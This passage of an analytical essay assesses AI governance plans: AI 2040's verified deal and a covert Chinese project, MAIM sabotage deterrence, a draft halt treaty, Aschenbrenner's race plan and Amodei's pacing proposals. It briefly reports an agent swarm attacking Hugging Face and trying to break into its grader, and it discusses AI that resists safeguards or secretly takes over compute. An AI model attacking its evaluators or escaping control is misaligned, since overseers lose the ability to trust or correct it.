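Policy plans can have miracle steps too. Writers on AI policy often say that something will become possible once there is enough political will, and they describe that will as something that "emerges", "appears" or "manifests", as if no one had to do anything to create it. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040*, a commenter who wants a ban on AI research hoped for "a rapid appearance of enough political will". Kokotajlo, asked about stricter controls on publishing research, wrote that he was open to them "if the political will for it manifests" and the drawbacks could be dealt with. This is harmless, because he treats political will as a condition and nothing else in his plan depends on it. It becomes a problem when a planner assumes that the will is going to exist by a certain date.

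The step "political will emerges" does badly on the five tests. It has no actor, since will is a state of many people's minds, and no mechanism, unless the planner says what would change those minds. It seems to pass the test of a smaller instance, because governments have sometimes found the will quickly, as they did over the ozone layer, but people remember these cases more readily than the ones where the will never came. Planners can't estimate the cost of an event that nobody brings about, and they seldom include a fallback, because the rest of the plan depends on this step.

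The commenter was frank about the next gap. They wrote that a ban would give humanity time for "some miracle", and their best guess was that space aliens might turn up and save us. Calling this step a miracle doesn't answer any of the five questions.

*A short summary of AI 2040* points out that even someone who likes the plan has to ask how anyone would get and keep the political will for it. For its later years, the scenario relies on trustworthy AI advisers, which replaces a political step with a technical one that also has to pass the tests. The steps then depend on each other, because people need the deal to gain time to make AI trustworthy, and they need trustworthy AI to keep up support for the deal.

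A plan that calls for political will can name who will secure it and what it will cost. New START needed two thirds of the votes in the US Senate in 2010. The Obama administration courted doubtful Republicans, partly by promising about $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain American warheads. The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26, with 13 Republicans in favour. Jon Kyl, the Republican senator who had pressed hardest for the money, still voted against the treaty.

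The same treatment improves the invented plan for a verified limit on AI training, which begins with both leaders deciding to negotiate. Its author could write instead that, in early 2027, the American president's national security adviser proposes a joint trial of inspection equipment at one data centre in each country. The trial would cost millions of dollars instead of billions. The two governments agreed on something smaller and much easier in September 2026, a channel for reporting AI incidents. If Beijing refuses the trial, Washington can run it at home and have tested equipment ready for later. The author still has to explain why the adviser would make the proposal, but now knows whom to ask.

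## What happens when cheaters and opponents respond to the plan?

A joint trial of inspection equipment, like the one the national security adviser might propose, would test the devices among people who want them to work. A government that planned to cheat later would watch the trial to learn what the devices miss.

Adversaries can read a plan and adapt to it, while technical obstacles stay the same. Docking two spacecraft was hard in 1966, but the physics didn't change when NASA published its plans. In October 2022 the United States banned exports of the best AI chips to China, under a rule that depended partly on how fast the chips exchange data with one another. Nvidia soon legally offered Chinese customers versions with slower links. The government tightened the rule a year later, and Nvidia designed another chip that met the new limit, while smugglers ignored the rule.

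Suppose a government could hide chips in three ways, and inspectors would catch the first two 90 per cent of the time and the third 30 per cent of the time. If the government picked a method at random, inspectors would catch it 70 per cent of the time. But a government that knows how the inspectors work would pick the third method, and they would catch it only 30 per cent of the time. Improving the first two checks to 99 per cent would raise the average across the three methods to 76 per cent, but inspectors would still catch this government only 30 per cent of the time.

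Designers of inspection schemes try to solve this with several layers, each able to catch a violation on its own. Six layers that each caught half of all violations would miss only one in 64 if they failed independently, as they would in accidents. But a government can order everyone at a site to lie, and that one order may defeat several layers at once.

### Who is usually missing

The response planners most often leave out is cheating by a signatory. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded a secret weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. Russia admitted to it in 1992. The convention had no inspectors, so AI plans that include them start from a better position.

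A signatory can also cheat more or less in the open. A commenter under the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* imagined an Indian company publishing a training method with too little detail for others to reproduce it. An American agency with 200 staff hears from academics that the company's model seems smarter. By the time the agency has raised this with Indian regulators, firms in Europe and America have probably copied the method, and nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over an AI that is slightly smoother to use. The commenter guessed that rules like these could slow research by at most a factor of two, and that the companies and countries most willing to skirt them would gain an advantage. An estimate of the danger from hidden data centres would leave out this kind of cheating, because it doesn't require hiding one.

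Leaders may also want something different from what their country wants. Another commenter in the same discussion objected that the scenario explains what China would gain from a deal but not what Xi Jinping and his circle would gain. Ordinary Chinese people would become much richer, while the leaders would lose power over them. Someone replied that the leaders would otherwise lose the race to the United States, which would put them in greater danger of losing power or even their lives. That could be reason enough to sign, but leaders who fear for their position also have a motive to keep one project that foreigners can't inspect.

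States outside the deal get little attention. In Astral Codex Ten's account, other countries join *AI 2040*'s arrangement as something like non-voting observers and receive data centres and a share of the wealth. Scott Alexander calls this "a nice gesture" that isn't strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI. That is roughly true of training the largest models, but not of supplying chips. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and most of those chips come from Taiwan. Outsiders can also use members' help for their own purposes. India never signed the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 1974 it tested a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

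Firms and voters who would lose money might also resist the plan. Volkswagen got around a strict limit on exhaust fumes with software that recognised the official test and cleaned the exhaust properly only while the test was running. The company admitted that about 11 million cars had it. An AI firm with a profitable model would have similar reasons to look for ways to cheat a test under a new rule. Voters hold shares, often through their pensions, and a commenter on *AI 2040* expected a stock market crash on the day of the announcement. The commenter guessed that it would be 30 to 50 per cent as large as the crash that would follow if governments destroyed the chip industry, and called the outcry one of the main political barriers. Another participant thought investors would also see a good chance of the pause ending soon, which would soften the fall.

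A later government may disagree with the one that signed the deal. Australia began charging large polluters for their carbon emissions in July 2012. The opposition campaigned against the charge, won the 2013 election and abolished it in 2014. Friedman makes the same point about *AI 2040*, arguing that monitoring can help show whether a state has broken its obligations but doesn't give it a reason to keep accepting the deal as its leaders and relative power change.

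AI systems could also become adversaries, because a capable system whose aims differ from its developers' may respond to the safeguards around it.

### What is 1.5 per cent a share of?

*AI 2040* covers the most obvious way to cheat in a branch where China signs the deal and runs a covert project anyway. The covert project has computing power equal to about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The world has the equivalent of about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half of that is used for AI research and development.

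These figures don't seem to match the expectation that governments will trace 98.5 per cent of chips. If that is a share of the world's chips, governments would miss 3 million, six times as many as the covert project has. The percentage probably applies to each country separately. Astral Codex Ten describes the Americans as confident that at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips are in inspected data centres, and the Chinese as equally confident about America's. The covert project's 500,000 chips would then be 1.5 per cent of about 33 million, so the figures agree if China owns about a sixth of the world's chips. Astral Codex Ten does not give China's total, so this explanation is this report's own reconstruction.

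The reconstruction is plausible. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled to China through 2025, roughly a third of all the computing power China had. That implies a total of about 2 million, which would have to grow by a factor of about 2.5 each year to reach 33 million by the start of 2029. That is fast, but the scenario as a whole requires growth at least that fast.

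The same report makes the 1.5 per cent harder to believe. Epoch AI is 90 per cent confident that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, and its median estimate is larger than the covert project in the scenario. Inspectors would rely on sales records for many chips, and the records for smuggled chips are misleading. Many of these chips are probably in ordinary data centres that inspectors would find anyway, and chips bought before 2026 will be old by 2030. Even so, finding all but 1.5 per cent of a country's chips would be hard if a third of them arrived by routes designed to conceal the buyer.

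Inspectors could not find a missing 1.5 per cent by comparing China's declaration with an outside estimate. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* treats such estimates as reliable only to within an order of magnitude. It also cautions that the H100-equivalent counts only the operations a chip can perform per second, not its memory or software.

A cheater could in theory train a frontier model without AI chips by linking ordinary phones and computers. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, *AI 2040* estimates that this would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world today. No government could enlist that many in secret, though *AI 2040* flags a risk if the production of consumer devices grows a great deal.

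### Why the covert project takes so long

The authors put the chance that the covert project wins at under 10 per cent. To win, it has to remain undetected and progress fast enough. The project's slow pace puzzled readers of the branch. In the version without a deal, superintelligence arrives in 2031, about a year after the pause would have taken full effect, yet the covert project seems to need until about 2044. One reader asked why it takes more than ten years to do one year's work.

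The authors' short answer is that computing power drives progress, and the covert project has very little. With 500,000 H100-equivalents against about 100 million in use for research, it has 200 times less than the world it left behind. If progress were proportional to computing power, one year's work would take 200 years. The authors use a more detailed model, but a simple rule comes close to its result. Let C be the computing power that the race would have used, H the computing power of the covert project, and b the factor by which a breakthrough reduces the computing power needed. If speed rises with the square root of effective computing power, the time to finish one year's work is

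T = √(C / (b × H)) years.

With C at 100 million, H at 500,000 and no breakthrough (b = 1), T is about 14 years, which brings the project to 2044. This report uses the square root because it reproduces that date, and nothing else about the rule comes from the paper.

The cheater also has to keep the project hidden for all of those years. Suppose the other side has a 15 per cent chance of discovering it each year. The chance that it stays hidden for T years is then 0.85 to the power T, or about 10 per cent for 14 years. The table shows how the 14 years and the 10 per cent change if the hidden stock is larger or a breakthrough makes training ten times cheaper.

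| Hidden H100-equivalents | Breakthrough | Years needed | Chance of staying hidden that long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | None | 14.1 | 10% |
| 500,000 | Training ten times cheaper | 4.5 | 48% |
| 3 million | None | 5.8 | 39% |
| 3 million | Training ten times cheaper | 1.8 | 74% |

The low chance of success depends heavily on the project being small and on nobody finding a much cheaper way to train AI. The rows for 3 million show why it matters what the 1.5 per cent refers to. The rule leaves out some things that would hurt the cheater. For instance, one commenter thought most of these chips fail after about five years of use, and a covert project could not easily buy replacements.

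### If someone finds a cheaper method

Many readers focused on the possibility of a breakthrough. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought researchers would probably discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to make an AI superhumanly capable on modest hardware. The commenter therefore wanted penalties for sharing new results, much as governments restrict what experts may publish about nuclear weapons and military radar. A reader of another AI Futures Project post thought unconventional analogue machines could do the same computations as current hardware at least a million times more efficiently, and expected them to start gaining ground around 2030 to 2035.

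This worry is more serious for *AI 2040* than for most plans, because its rule on publishing research would give the covert project virtually every improvement too. The plan is therefore for AI to improve mainly through more chips, which a covert project can't get, while regulators hold back better algorithms. *AI 2040* also predicts that publication will discourage firms from paying for research that rivals can copy at once. But one participant in the discussion reports that Romeo Dean, a co-author, said on a podcast that most of the slowdown in algorithms has to come from regulators, not from publication alone. The slowdown would then depend mainly on the same officials who failed to keep up in the story of the Indian company.

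Others doubted that a breakthrough of this size is likely. One commenter estimated that about 90 per cent of progress in algorithms takes large amounts of computing power to discover or use, so a covert project with few chips would gain little. The commenter still called the question an important crux.

Daniel Kokotajlo objected that the proposed secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and the companies' safety measures. Another participant pointed out that secrecy might not help with governments. If Chinese and American officials sat in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of the breakthrough, and each could secretly run the new AI on a few machines. The commenter who wanted secrecy accepted that this would be very bad news and thought extinction would still probably follow within three years. The main purpose of the restrictions was to delay the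 discovery. Neither side had a way to keep a deal stable after such a discovery, so the size of the hidden stock matters only until someone makes that discovery.

A breakthrough would also change how much a covert AI could do. Some commenters preferred to destroy the chip factories, so that nobody could restart quickly if the deal failed. One *AI 2040* author replied that 100,000 hidden chips would matter little in a world full of advanced AI but might be decisive in a world that had dismantled its computers. The commenter disagreed, arguing that in *AI 2040* a secret AI smarter than the rest might take over a few per cent of the world's vast computing power and connect it to a large existing workforce of robots. Without that computing power and those robots, it would have to build its own factories, which rivals could spot by satellite and bomb.

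### Does cheating have to win to pay?

The authors conclude from the low odds that a covert project would not be worth attempting. A reader at the AI Futures Project objected that slowing America might be a goal in itself for China, so signing the deal and then cheating would benefit China even if the covert project failed.

The objection runs two decisions together. America slows down because China signed, and an honest signatory gets that benefit as well. The covert project is a further choice, which adds a chance of winning and a risk of discovery. If p is the chance of winning, V the value of winning, d the chance of being caught and L what the cheat loses when that happens, cheating pays when

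p × V > d × L.

If p is 10 per cent and d is 70 per cent, V has to be more than seven times L. A government that only wants to slow its rival doesn't need to take that risk.

The objection works much better as a warning about why a government might sign. A state could comply for years and pass every inspection while it caught up with the waiting leader, then leave once it had no more to gain. Another comment in the same discussion describes the plan this way: America gives up some of its lead so that the world gets several years of research, knowing that China will cheat in small ways and eventually leave, and bets that this is still better than the alternative. That may well be a good bet, but the plan then has to work with a partner who intends to leave.

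The size of L is also uncertain. Early in the deal, a cheat who is discovered would lose a share in an enormous economic boom. A government has little left to lose near the end, or whenever it expects the deal to collapse anyway. A leader who shares the doubts raised in the paper about whether the deal will last might start a covert project as insurance, with no intention of breaking the deal first. The other side could not tell this project from an attempt to win.

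One of the scenario's authors also replied to a reader who feared that the United States would give up its lead and then lose to a hidden project. The author wrote that by 2040 better technology, including lie detectors for people, would make governments very confident that no covert project existed, and that inspectors would very likely have found a project of that size even without the technology. Somebody still has to show that such lie detectors are possible.

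### A plan that starts with the adversary

Some planners assume that rivals will be hostile and try to use that hostility to keep the peace. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that proposals for an American "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence first wrongly assume that rivals would let it happen. China would have strong reasons to interfere, because it would be at the mercy of the United States if the Americans kept control of their superintelligence, and in danger along with everyone else if they lost control.

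From this, Hendrycks and colleagues derive Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, named after the mutual assured destruction that nuclear powers threaten. Any state that bids for sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals would start with spying, then move to covert sabotage, such as tampering with a training run. If that failed, they could launch cyberattacks on the power supply or cooling systems and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Because each government expects this, none makes the bid. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the great powers are already in roughly this position, since data centres are large and easy to damage. They advise governments to make the steps of escalation clear to one another, to build large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill few people, and to consider inspections that let a state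 show its projects are not dangerous.

The paper also covers economic competition and keeping dangerous AI from terrorists, but its deterrence proposal attracted most of the criticism. The deterrence proposal needs no treaty, trust or goodwill, so it looks like the opposite of *AI 2040*.

### What the critics found

Deterrence works only if the rival can see the forbidden project in time. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold discusses this problem in a 2025 essay, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. Spies can count chips and buildings, but these are an imperfect guide to how close a project is to superintelligence. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many American observers with a model that rivalled the best American ones despite export controls. A rival may also mistake a data centre that only serves customers for a forbidden project and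 bomb it.

A related problem is deciding what should trigger an attack. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the most obvious trigger, AI that rapidly improves itself without human help, could come too late for anyone to respond, and that governments would need earlier and clearer limits. The institute campaigns for a halt, so it has a reason to favour early triggers, but choosing a trigger would be difficult regardless.

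Critics also noticed that the punishment is limited. Nuclear deterrence rests on the expectation that an attacker would lose its cities. A state that loses a race under MAIM would lose some data centres, and could rebuild them. To see how much this matters, let W be the value of winning the race, L the loss from sabotage, and x the chance that sabotage stops the project. Racing is worth (1 − x)W − xL on average, compared with nothing for staying out. So sabotage deters the racer only if

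x > W / (W + L).

If the loss is a thousand times the prize, a 0.1 per cent chance of that loss is enough to deter cheating, but if the prize is ten times the loss, the chance has to exceed 91 per cent. Superintelligence is supposed to be an enormous prize, and losing a few data centres is modest in comparison.

The chance x is also a product, because the rival has to notice the project, decide to attack, and succeed. If these chances are 80, 50 and 60 per cent, x is 24 per cent, and perfect spying would raise it only to 30 per cent. A government might well decide against attacking, because the victim could retaliate by other means and start a war.

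Targets of earlier sabotage have also adapted. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq started a larger and better hidden programme to enrich uranium. Inspectors discovered its extent only after the Gulf War of 1991, and historians still argue about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or brought it closer. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed perhaps a thousand of Iran's enrichment centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them within months.

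### The defence, and the rival's missing choices

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue partly that the alternatives, a race without deterrence or a treaty without enforcement, also have serious problems. They add that deterrence can work without complete knowledge of rivals' projects. A project to build superintelligence would need huge data centres and many employees, and foreign agencies can try to spy on the employees' phones and messages. Nuclear powers have lived with unclear red lines for decades, and some vagueness about what would provoke an attack can make a cautious government keep further from doing so. Threats of sabotage could also push governments towards agreed limits and inspections, because each would want to convince the others that it had nothing they needed to sabotage.

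Most of this is reasonable, and the part about bargaining may be the best argument for the proposal because it answers the claim that deterrence would be useless. But MAIM still depends on a rival that notices the project at about the right time, interprets it correctly, and attacks hard enough to stop it without starting a war. The state under attack must then give up or negotiate. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid relying on a cooperative partner, but they rely instead on an enemy that acts as their plan requires.

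Instead of destroying the data centre, a rival could steal the finished model, which might be easier and would give it a superintelligence of its own. It could attack years early, because the target will be harder to hit later. It could hit the factories in Taiwan that make the chips, or decide that being second is tolerable and do nothing. The racing state's most obvious response is to spread its training runs over many sites and protect them.

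*AI 2040* has a similar but smaller weakness in its treatment of cheating. It gives a covert Chinese project a budget and estimates its odds at under 10 per cent. But that figure applies to only one strategy, in which China diverts chips at the start and works on them alone for more than a decade. The estimate does not cover a government that exploits vague rules in the open, waits for a breakthrough, or complies until it is ready to leave. A government comparing these options would have little reason to choose the one *AI 2040* analyses.

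A plan cannot include a branch for every choice, and any plan would fail on paper against a cheater who could do anything. A fairer test is whether the plan considers what the adversary would do after the planner has answered its first move. In MAIM, the adversary's first move is easy to predict. The threat works only while data centres remain open to attack, so a government that wanted superintelligence would build its next data centre under a mountain. Its rival would then have to decide whether to bomb the construction site.

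## Do advocates work backward from the policy they already prefer?

Deterrence by sabotage depends on rivals attacking at the right moment, and *AI 2040* depends on the American government making good decisions for eleven years. Both plans rely on a favourable assumption where they most need one. A common explanation is that planners choose a policy first and find reasons for it afterwards. People make this charge against campaigners who want a halt, investors who want a race, and company heads who think companies like theirs should lead.

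Nobody can observe an advocate's motives directly, and even an honest advocate may not know whether they believed the argument before they wanted the policy. But advocates publish a lot, and readers can check that work for signs that no evidence would have changed the conclusion.

### Three tests

One test of whether advocates chose their policy first is whether they judge rival plans more strictly than their own. Harsher criticism of rival plans is weak evidence by itself, because someone who compared the plans honestly would also find more faults in the ones they rejected. Suppose half of all advocates chose their policy first, and 90 per cent of them criticise rival plans more harshly than their own, compared with 60 per cent of other advocates. Seeing an advocate do this should then raise a reader's estimate that the advocate chose first from 50 per cent to only 60 per cent.

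An advocate who excuses a fault in their own plan but condemns it in a rival's is showing a telling sign of having chosen the policy first. In an invented example, if 60 per cent of advocates who chose first do this and 15 per cent of the others do, seeing it raises the estimated chance that an advocate chose first from 50 to 80 per cent. This is why it helps to look for an objection that the advocate applies to only one side.

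An advocate passes the change-of-mind test by naming something other people could observe that would make them drop the policy. "I would stop if I thought it was dangerous" fails because outsiders can't check what the advocate thinks.

One way to test whether advocates work backward from a preferred policy is to look at what they did when a step in their plan failed. They can always keep the same goal and add another step, so a longer plan proves little. If they lowered their odds of success, changed the goal or made a concession they would rather have avoided, that is better evidence that the facts had some influence.

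### A halt by treaty

In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI from advancing toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. The main limit is on the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need no permission.

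The ban would cover training runs as large as some that companies have already done. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips together. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak, so 16 of them running at half that speed would need about four years to reach the upper limit.

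Limiting computing power isn't enough, because researchers keep finding ways to do more with less. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If the trend holds for five years, a training run at the limit would produce a model that would take 243 times the limit to train today. Their draft treaty therefore restricts research as well, which they admit is normally a bad idea. They think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research, and that governments could check on them through interviews, intelligence gathering and whistleblowers.

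Scher and colleagues openly acknowledge that the treaty would give up useful AI, surrender the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, hurt industry and financial markets, and create some openings for authoritarian rule. They also write that the political will for it does not exist. They propose building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures that governments might accept now. A later version for a 2026 conference mentions that tens of thousands of people had signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, but it keeps the admission about political will, which a writer determined to make the treaty look close could easily have dropped.

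Scher and colleagues do less well on the scrutiny test. They object that having AI solve alignment requires early systems to be either aligned or controllable. They find each condition unlikely and call relying on such a plan an irresponsible gamble. Yet they are "optimistic" that strong verification and the political will to enforce it would stop rogue states under their own plan, and they believe that leaders who understood the danger would find that will. They demand justified confidence from the companies but ask readers to accept hope about the weakest part of the treaty.

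Scher and colleagues also call a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable, because regulators act on risks hundreds of times less likely. Suppose the treaty removes that risk while it holds and leaves it unchanged if it fails. A treaty with an even chance of failing would leave a 5 per cent risk of extinction. Cutting the risk a hundredfold, to 0.1 per cent, would require a treaty that fails no more than one time in a hundred, and they don't estimate how often it would fail. They could reasonably reply that a halt only has to be better than the alternatives, but then automated alignment research should be judged the same way.

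The companies' plan deserves more caution than the treaty because nobody could recover from losing control of a superintelligence, whereas a government can notice that a treaty is failing and respond. But this difference doesn't make the treaty any more likely to succeed.

Scher and colleagues are better than most advocates at saying what would change their minds. They say the halt could end after alignment researchers had a record of success lasting years, experts agreed on methods for superintelligence, and governments had strong controls on misuse. They also name developments that would break the treaty, such as training methods that need far less computing power. It is harder to tell what would persuade them not to start a halt. They say that leaders would still need years to deal with unemployment, misuse and concentrated power even if alignment turned out to be easy, that a 10 per cent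 chance of extinction is enough to justify a halt, and that worsening technical conditions are a reason to act sooner. There may be several good, independent reasons for a halt, but someone who had chosen a halt in advance would make the same arguments.

The institute's history is the best evidence against this charge. It was founded in 2000 to speed up the arrival of superintelligence, turned within a few years to making it safe, and then spent much of its effort on the mathematics of alignment. In January 2024 it announced that it would prioritise policy and public communication because it thought its research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time. People who give up their own research programme to campaign for a treaty probably didn't start out wanting one. This evidence applies more to the institute's leaders than to the people who wrote the draft, since a campaigning organisation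 tends to hire people who already agree with it.

### Winning the race

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team until the company dismissed him in April 2024. Two months later he published the essay *Situational Awareness*. He argued that computing power and better algorithms were each adding about half an order of magnitude a year, so AI able to do an AI researcher's job was plausible by 2027. He thought hundreds of millions of copies could then compress a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less.

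He concluded that the United States had to get there first. He thought it should guard its laboratories against Chinese spies, build the data centres at home or with allies, and expect the government to take charge of the work by 2027 or 2028. It could spend part of its lead on safety and offer other countries peaceful uses of AI if they agreed not to build dangerous systems, as it had done with nuclear technology.

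Some of Aschenbrenner's forecasts have held up well. By September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thought progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). In November he added that AI could not yet build its successors without people, though it might soon. Aschenbrenner's date of 2027 had not yet arrived.

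The expected lead over China has held up less well. Aschenbrenner wrote that whether the lead was one or two years or only one or two months would really matter for safety. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Aschenbrenner can fairly answer that he had warned about weak security and that nobody followed his advice to lock down the laboratories. But a plan to use the lead for safety work still depends on having that lead, regardless of who is to blame for its size.

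No government project had replaced the AI companies by December 2026. Anthropic had sold shares to the public, and the White House had signed a voluntary accord with the industry. Aschenbrenner's deadline was still at least a year away. He was also confident that researchers could solve alignment with help from AI. Whether they can is still an open question, and OpenAI had dissolved his old team the month before he published.

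The clearest fault in Aschenbrenner's essay is that he used China's fear of falling behind as a strong reason to reject a safety treaty but gave it too little weight in his own plan. He thought a treaty was fanciful because any government that took superintelligence seriously would also see that falling a few months behind might mean staying behind forever. But a Chinese government that believed this would not wait quietly while the United States won. Aschenbrenner did write about the danger of war. Still, Alex Amadori says in *The Three Filters*, an essay on why most plans to survive superintelligence fail, that Aschenbrenner and Amodei both treat the contest as research plus some spying and sabotage. Amadori expects a superpower that sees itself losing to attack the other's power grid, back a coup or invade.

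Amadori refers readers to Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* for an explanation of why superintelligence would be so powerful, and both men think that whoever builds it first could gain permanent control over everyone else. But Aschenbrenner concludes that America must win, while Amadori concludes that nobody should be allowed to compete. Their disagreement must therefore come from other beliefs, such as whether China would keep a deal and whether alignment is hard. If either man is working backward from a policy he already prefers, it would probably show in those beliefs.

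Aschenbrenner attached dates and growth rates to his timeline, so it could be proved wrong, but it is much less clear what would have made him give up on winning. He also founded an investment firm that bets on AI, which gives him a financial reason to want rapid progress, though he might equally have founded it because he believed his own forecast.

### Pacing by the companies

Amodei's essay appeared on 12 September 2026. He had thought that pausing AI made little sense in 2023, since models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compared studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind because AI was playing a growing part in its own development, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to break into the program that graded them. He feared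 that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

He proposed to slow the growth of AI's abilities in three steps:

1. Every leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
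3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators on its own, but the other two steps need partners by definition. *Should frontier AI development slow down?* in The Indian Express reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment. He also said that companies need not wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law to begin.

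Governments were less enthusiastic. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the essay a way to hold back Chinese AI. Later that month, the two governments agreed on the channel for reporting AI incidents.

#### The commercial interest

Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage or America's lead. Critics took the commercial benefit to be the real point. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei means what he says, but argues that every proposal helps Anthropic, which was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Karpf thinks Amodei puts business ahead of his safety concerns, because he "is not worried enough to delay going public". The American Conservative's *Dario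 Amodei's AI Cartel* adds that heavy rules would crush new firms that can't afford to comply.

Karpf's best argument is about the evaluators. Amodei cites bank supervisors, who sometimes work inside the banks they oversee, but Karpf points out that the law requires them to be there. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that if evaluators earn a fifth of what the Anthropic employees beside them earn, they will eventually apply for jobs there. If they earn the same, the money will come from funders with a stake in the company. He compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. The American Conservative says that Anthropic has since hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. If so, Karpf's concern about who pays evaluators already applies.

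Asking the government to require what Anthropic already does could be a way to burden rivals, or it could be consistency, and the two would look the same from outside. Proposals that would hurt Anthropic are better evidence of its motives. In a follow-up essay in November, Amodei asked for a law that would let states impose stricter rules and would not protect companies from lawsuits merely because they had complied with it. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally want the opposite on both points. Zvi Mowshowitz, who is often severe about Anthropic, strongly agreed with both requests in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

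The sacrifices Anthropic made at the same time were smaller. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a legal waiting period before a company could use a much more capable new model to improve the next one. He suggested 60 to 90 days. Anthropic would wait 14 days, as an experiment, and would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated the effects. In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the median results were:

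| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can automate nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days, for every model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days, for every model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The six-week training delay would hold back dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because research would continue in the meantime. These figures come from a model with wide uncertainty. The people who ran it want a much longer slowdown and favour a different method. Lifland also calls the 14 days non-negligible and useful as practice.

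Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report relayed in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Investors apparently didn't think the waiting period would cost the company much, though one morning's trading can have many causes.

#### Amodei under the three tests

Amodei judges a complete pause more strictly than his own plan. He calls it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but the global step in his plan needs those same states to cooperate and allow checks. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* notes that he wants America to slow down while widening its lead over China through limits on chips and tighter security. By the newspaper's count, his essay has three paragraphs about chips and one sentence about sharing incident data with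 Beijing. The newspaper adds that satellites could count the missiles covered by the SALT treaty of the 1970s, but nobody can measure how fast an AI improves itself, because a data centre training the AI's successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

In Amodei's defence, his steps can be useful separately. Evaluators are useful even if China refuses everything, and he says some steps may be much harder to achieve than others. Scher and colleagues' treaty has to cover every country, so it is reasonable to ask more of it at the start.

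Amodei's stated condition for changing his mind is weak. He believes that people can build AI safely, and says that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes this, or why he expects to notice if it stops being true. Mowshowitz would like Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country took part. The answer would show how much of Amodei's objection is about China. The New Indian Express describes four levels of possible cooperation with Beijing in the September essay, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause, so Amodei seems willing at least to list a pause as an option.

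Of the advocates, Amodei has the best record of revising his position. He publicly reversed his view on slowing down and named the events that changed his mind. In September he wanted companies to agree on standards while they waited for laws, which he said "can take time" (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). By November he was asking for laws covering most of what he wanted.

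The evaluators' access seems to have shrunk, however. Mowshowitz writes that the commitment has not fully held up in practice, because companies have intellectual property to hide and full access turned out to be expensive and annoying. In November Amodei asked for a law granting "roughly employee-like access", but his September promise didn't include the word "roughly". None of his revisions has changed his view that AI companies should keep building.

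### A critic who leaves his own plan out

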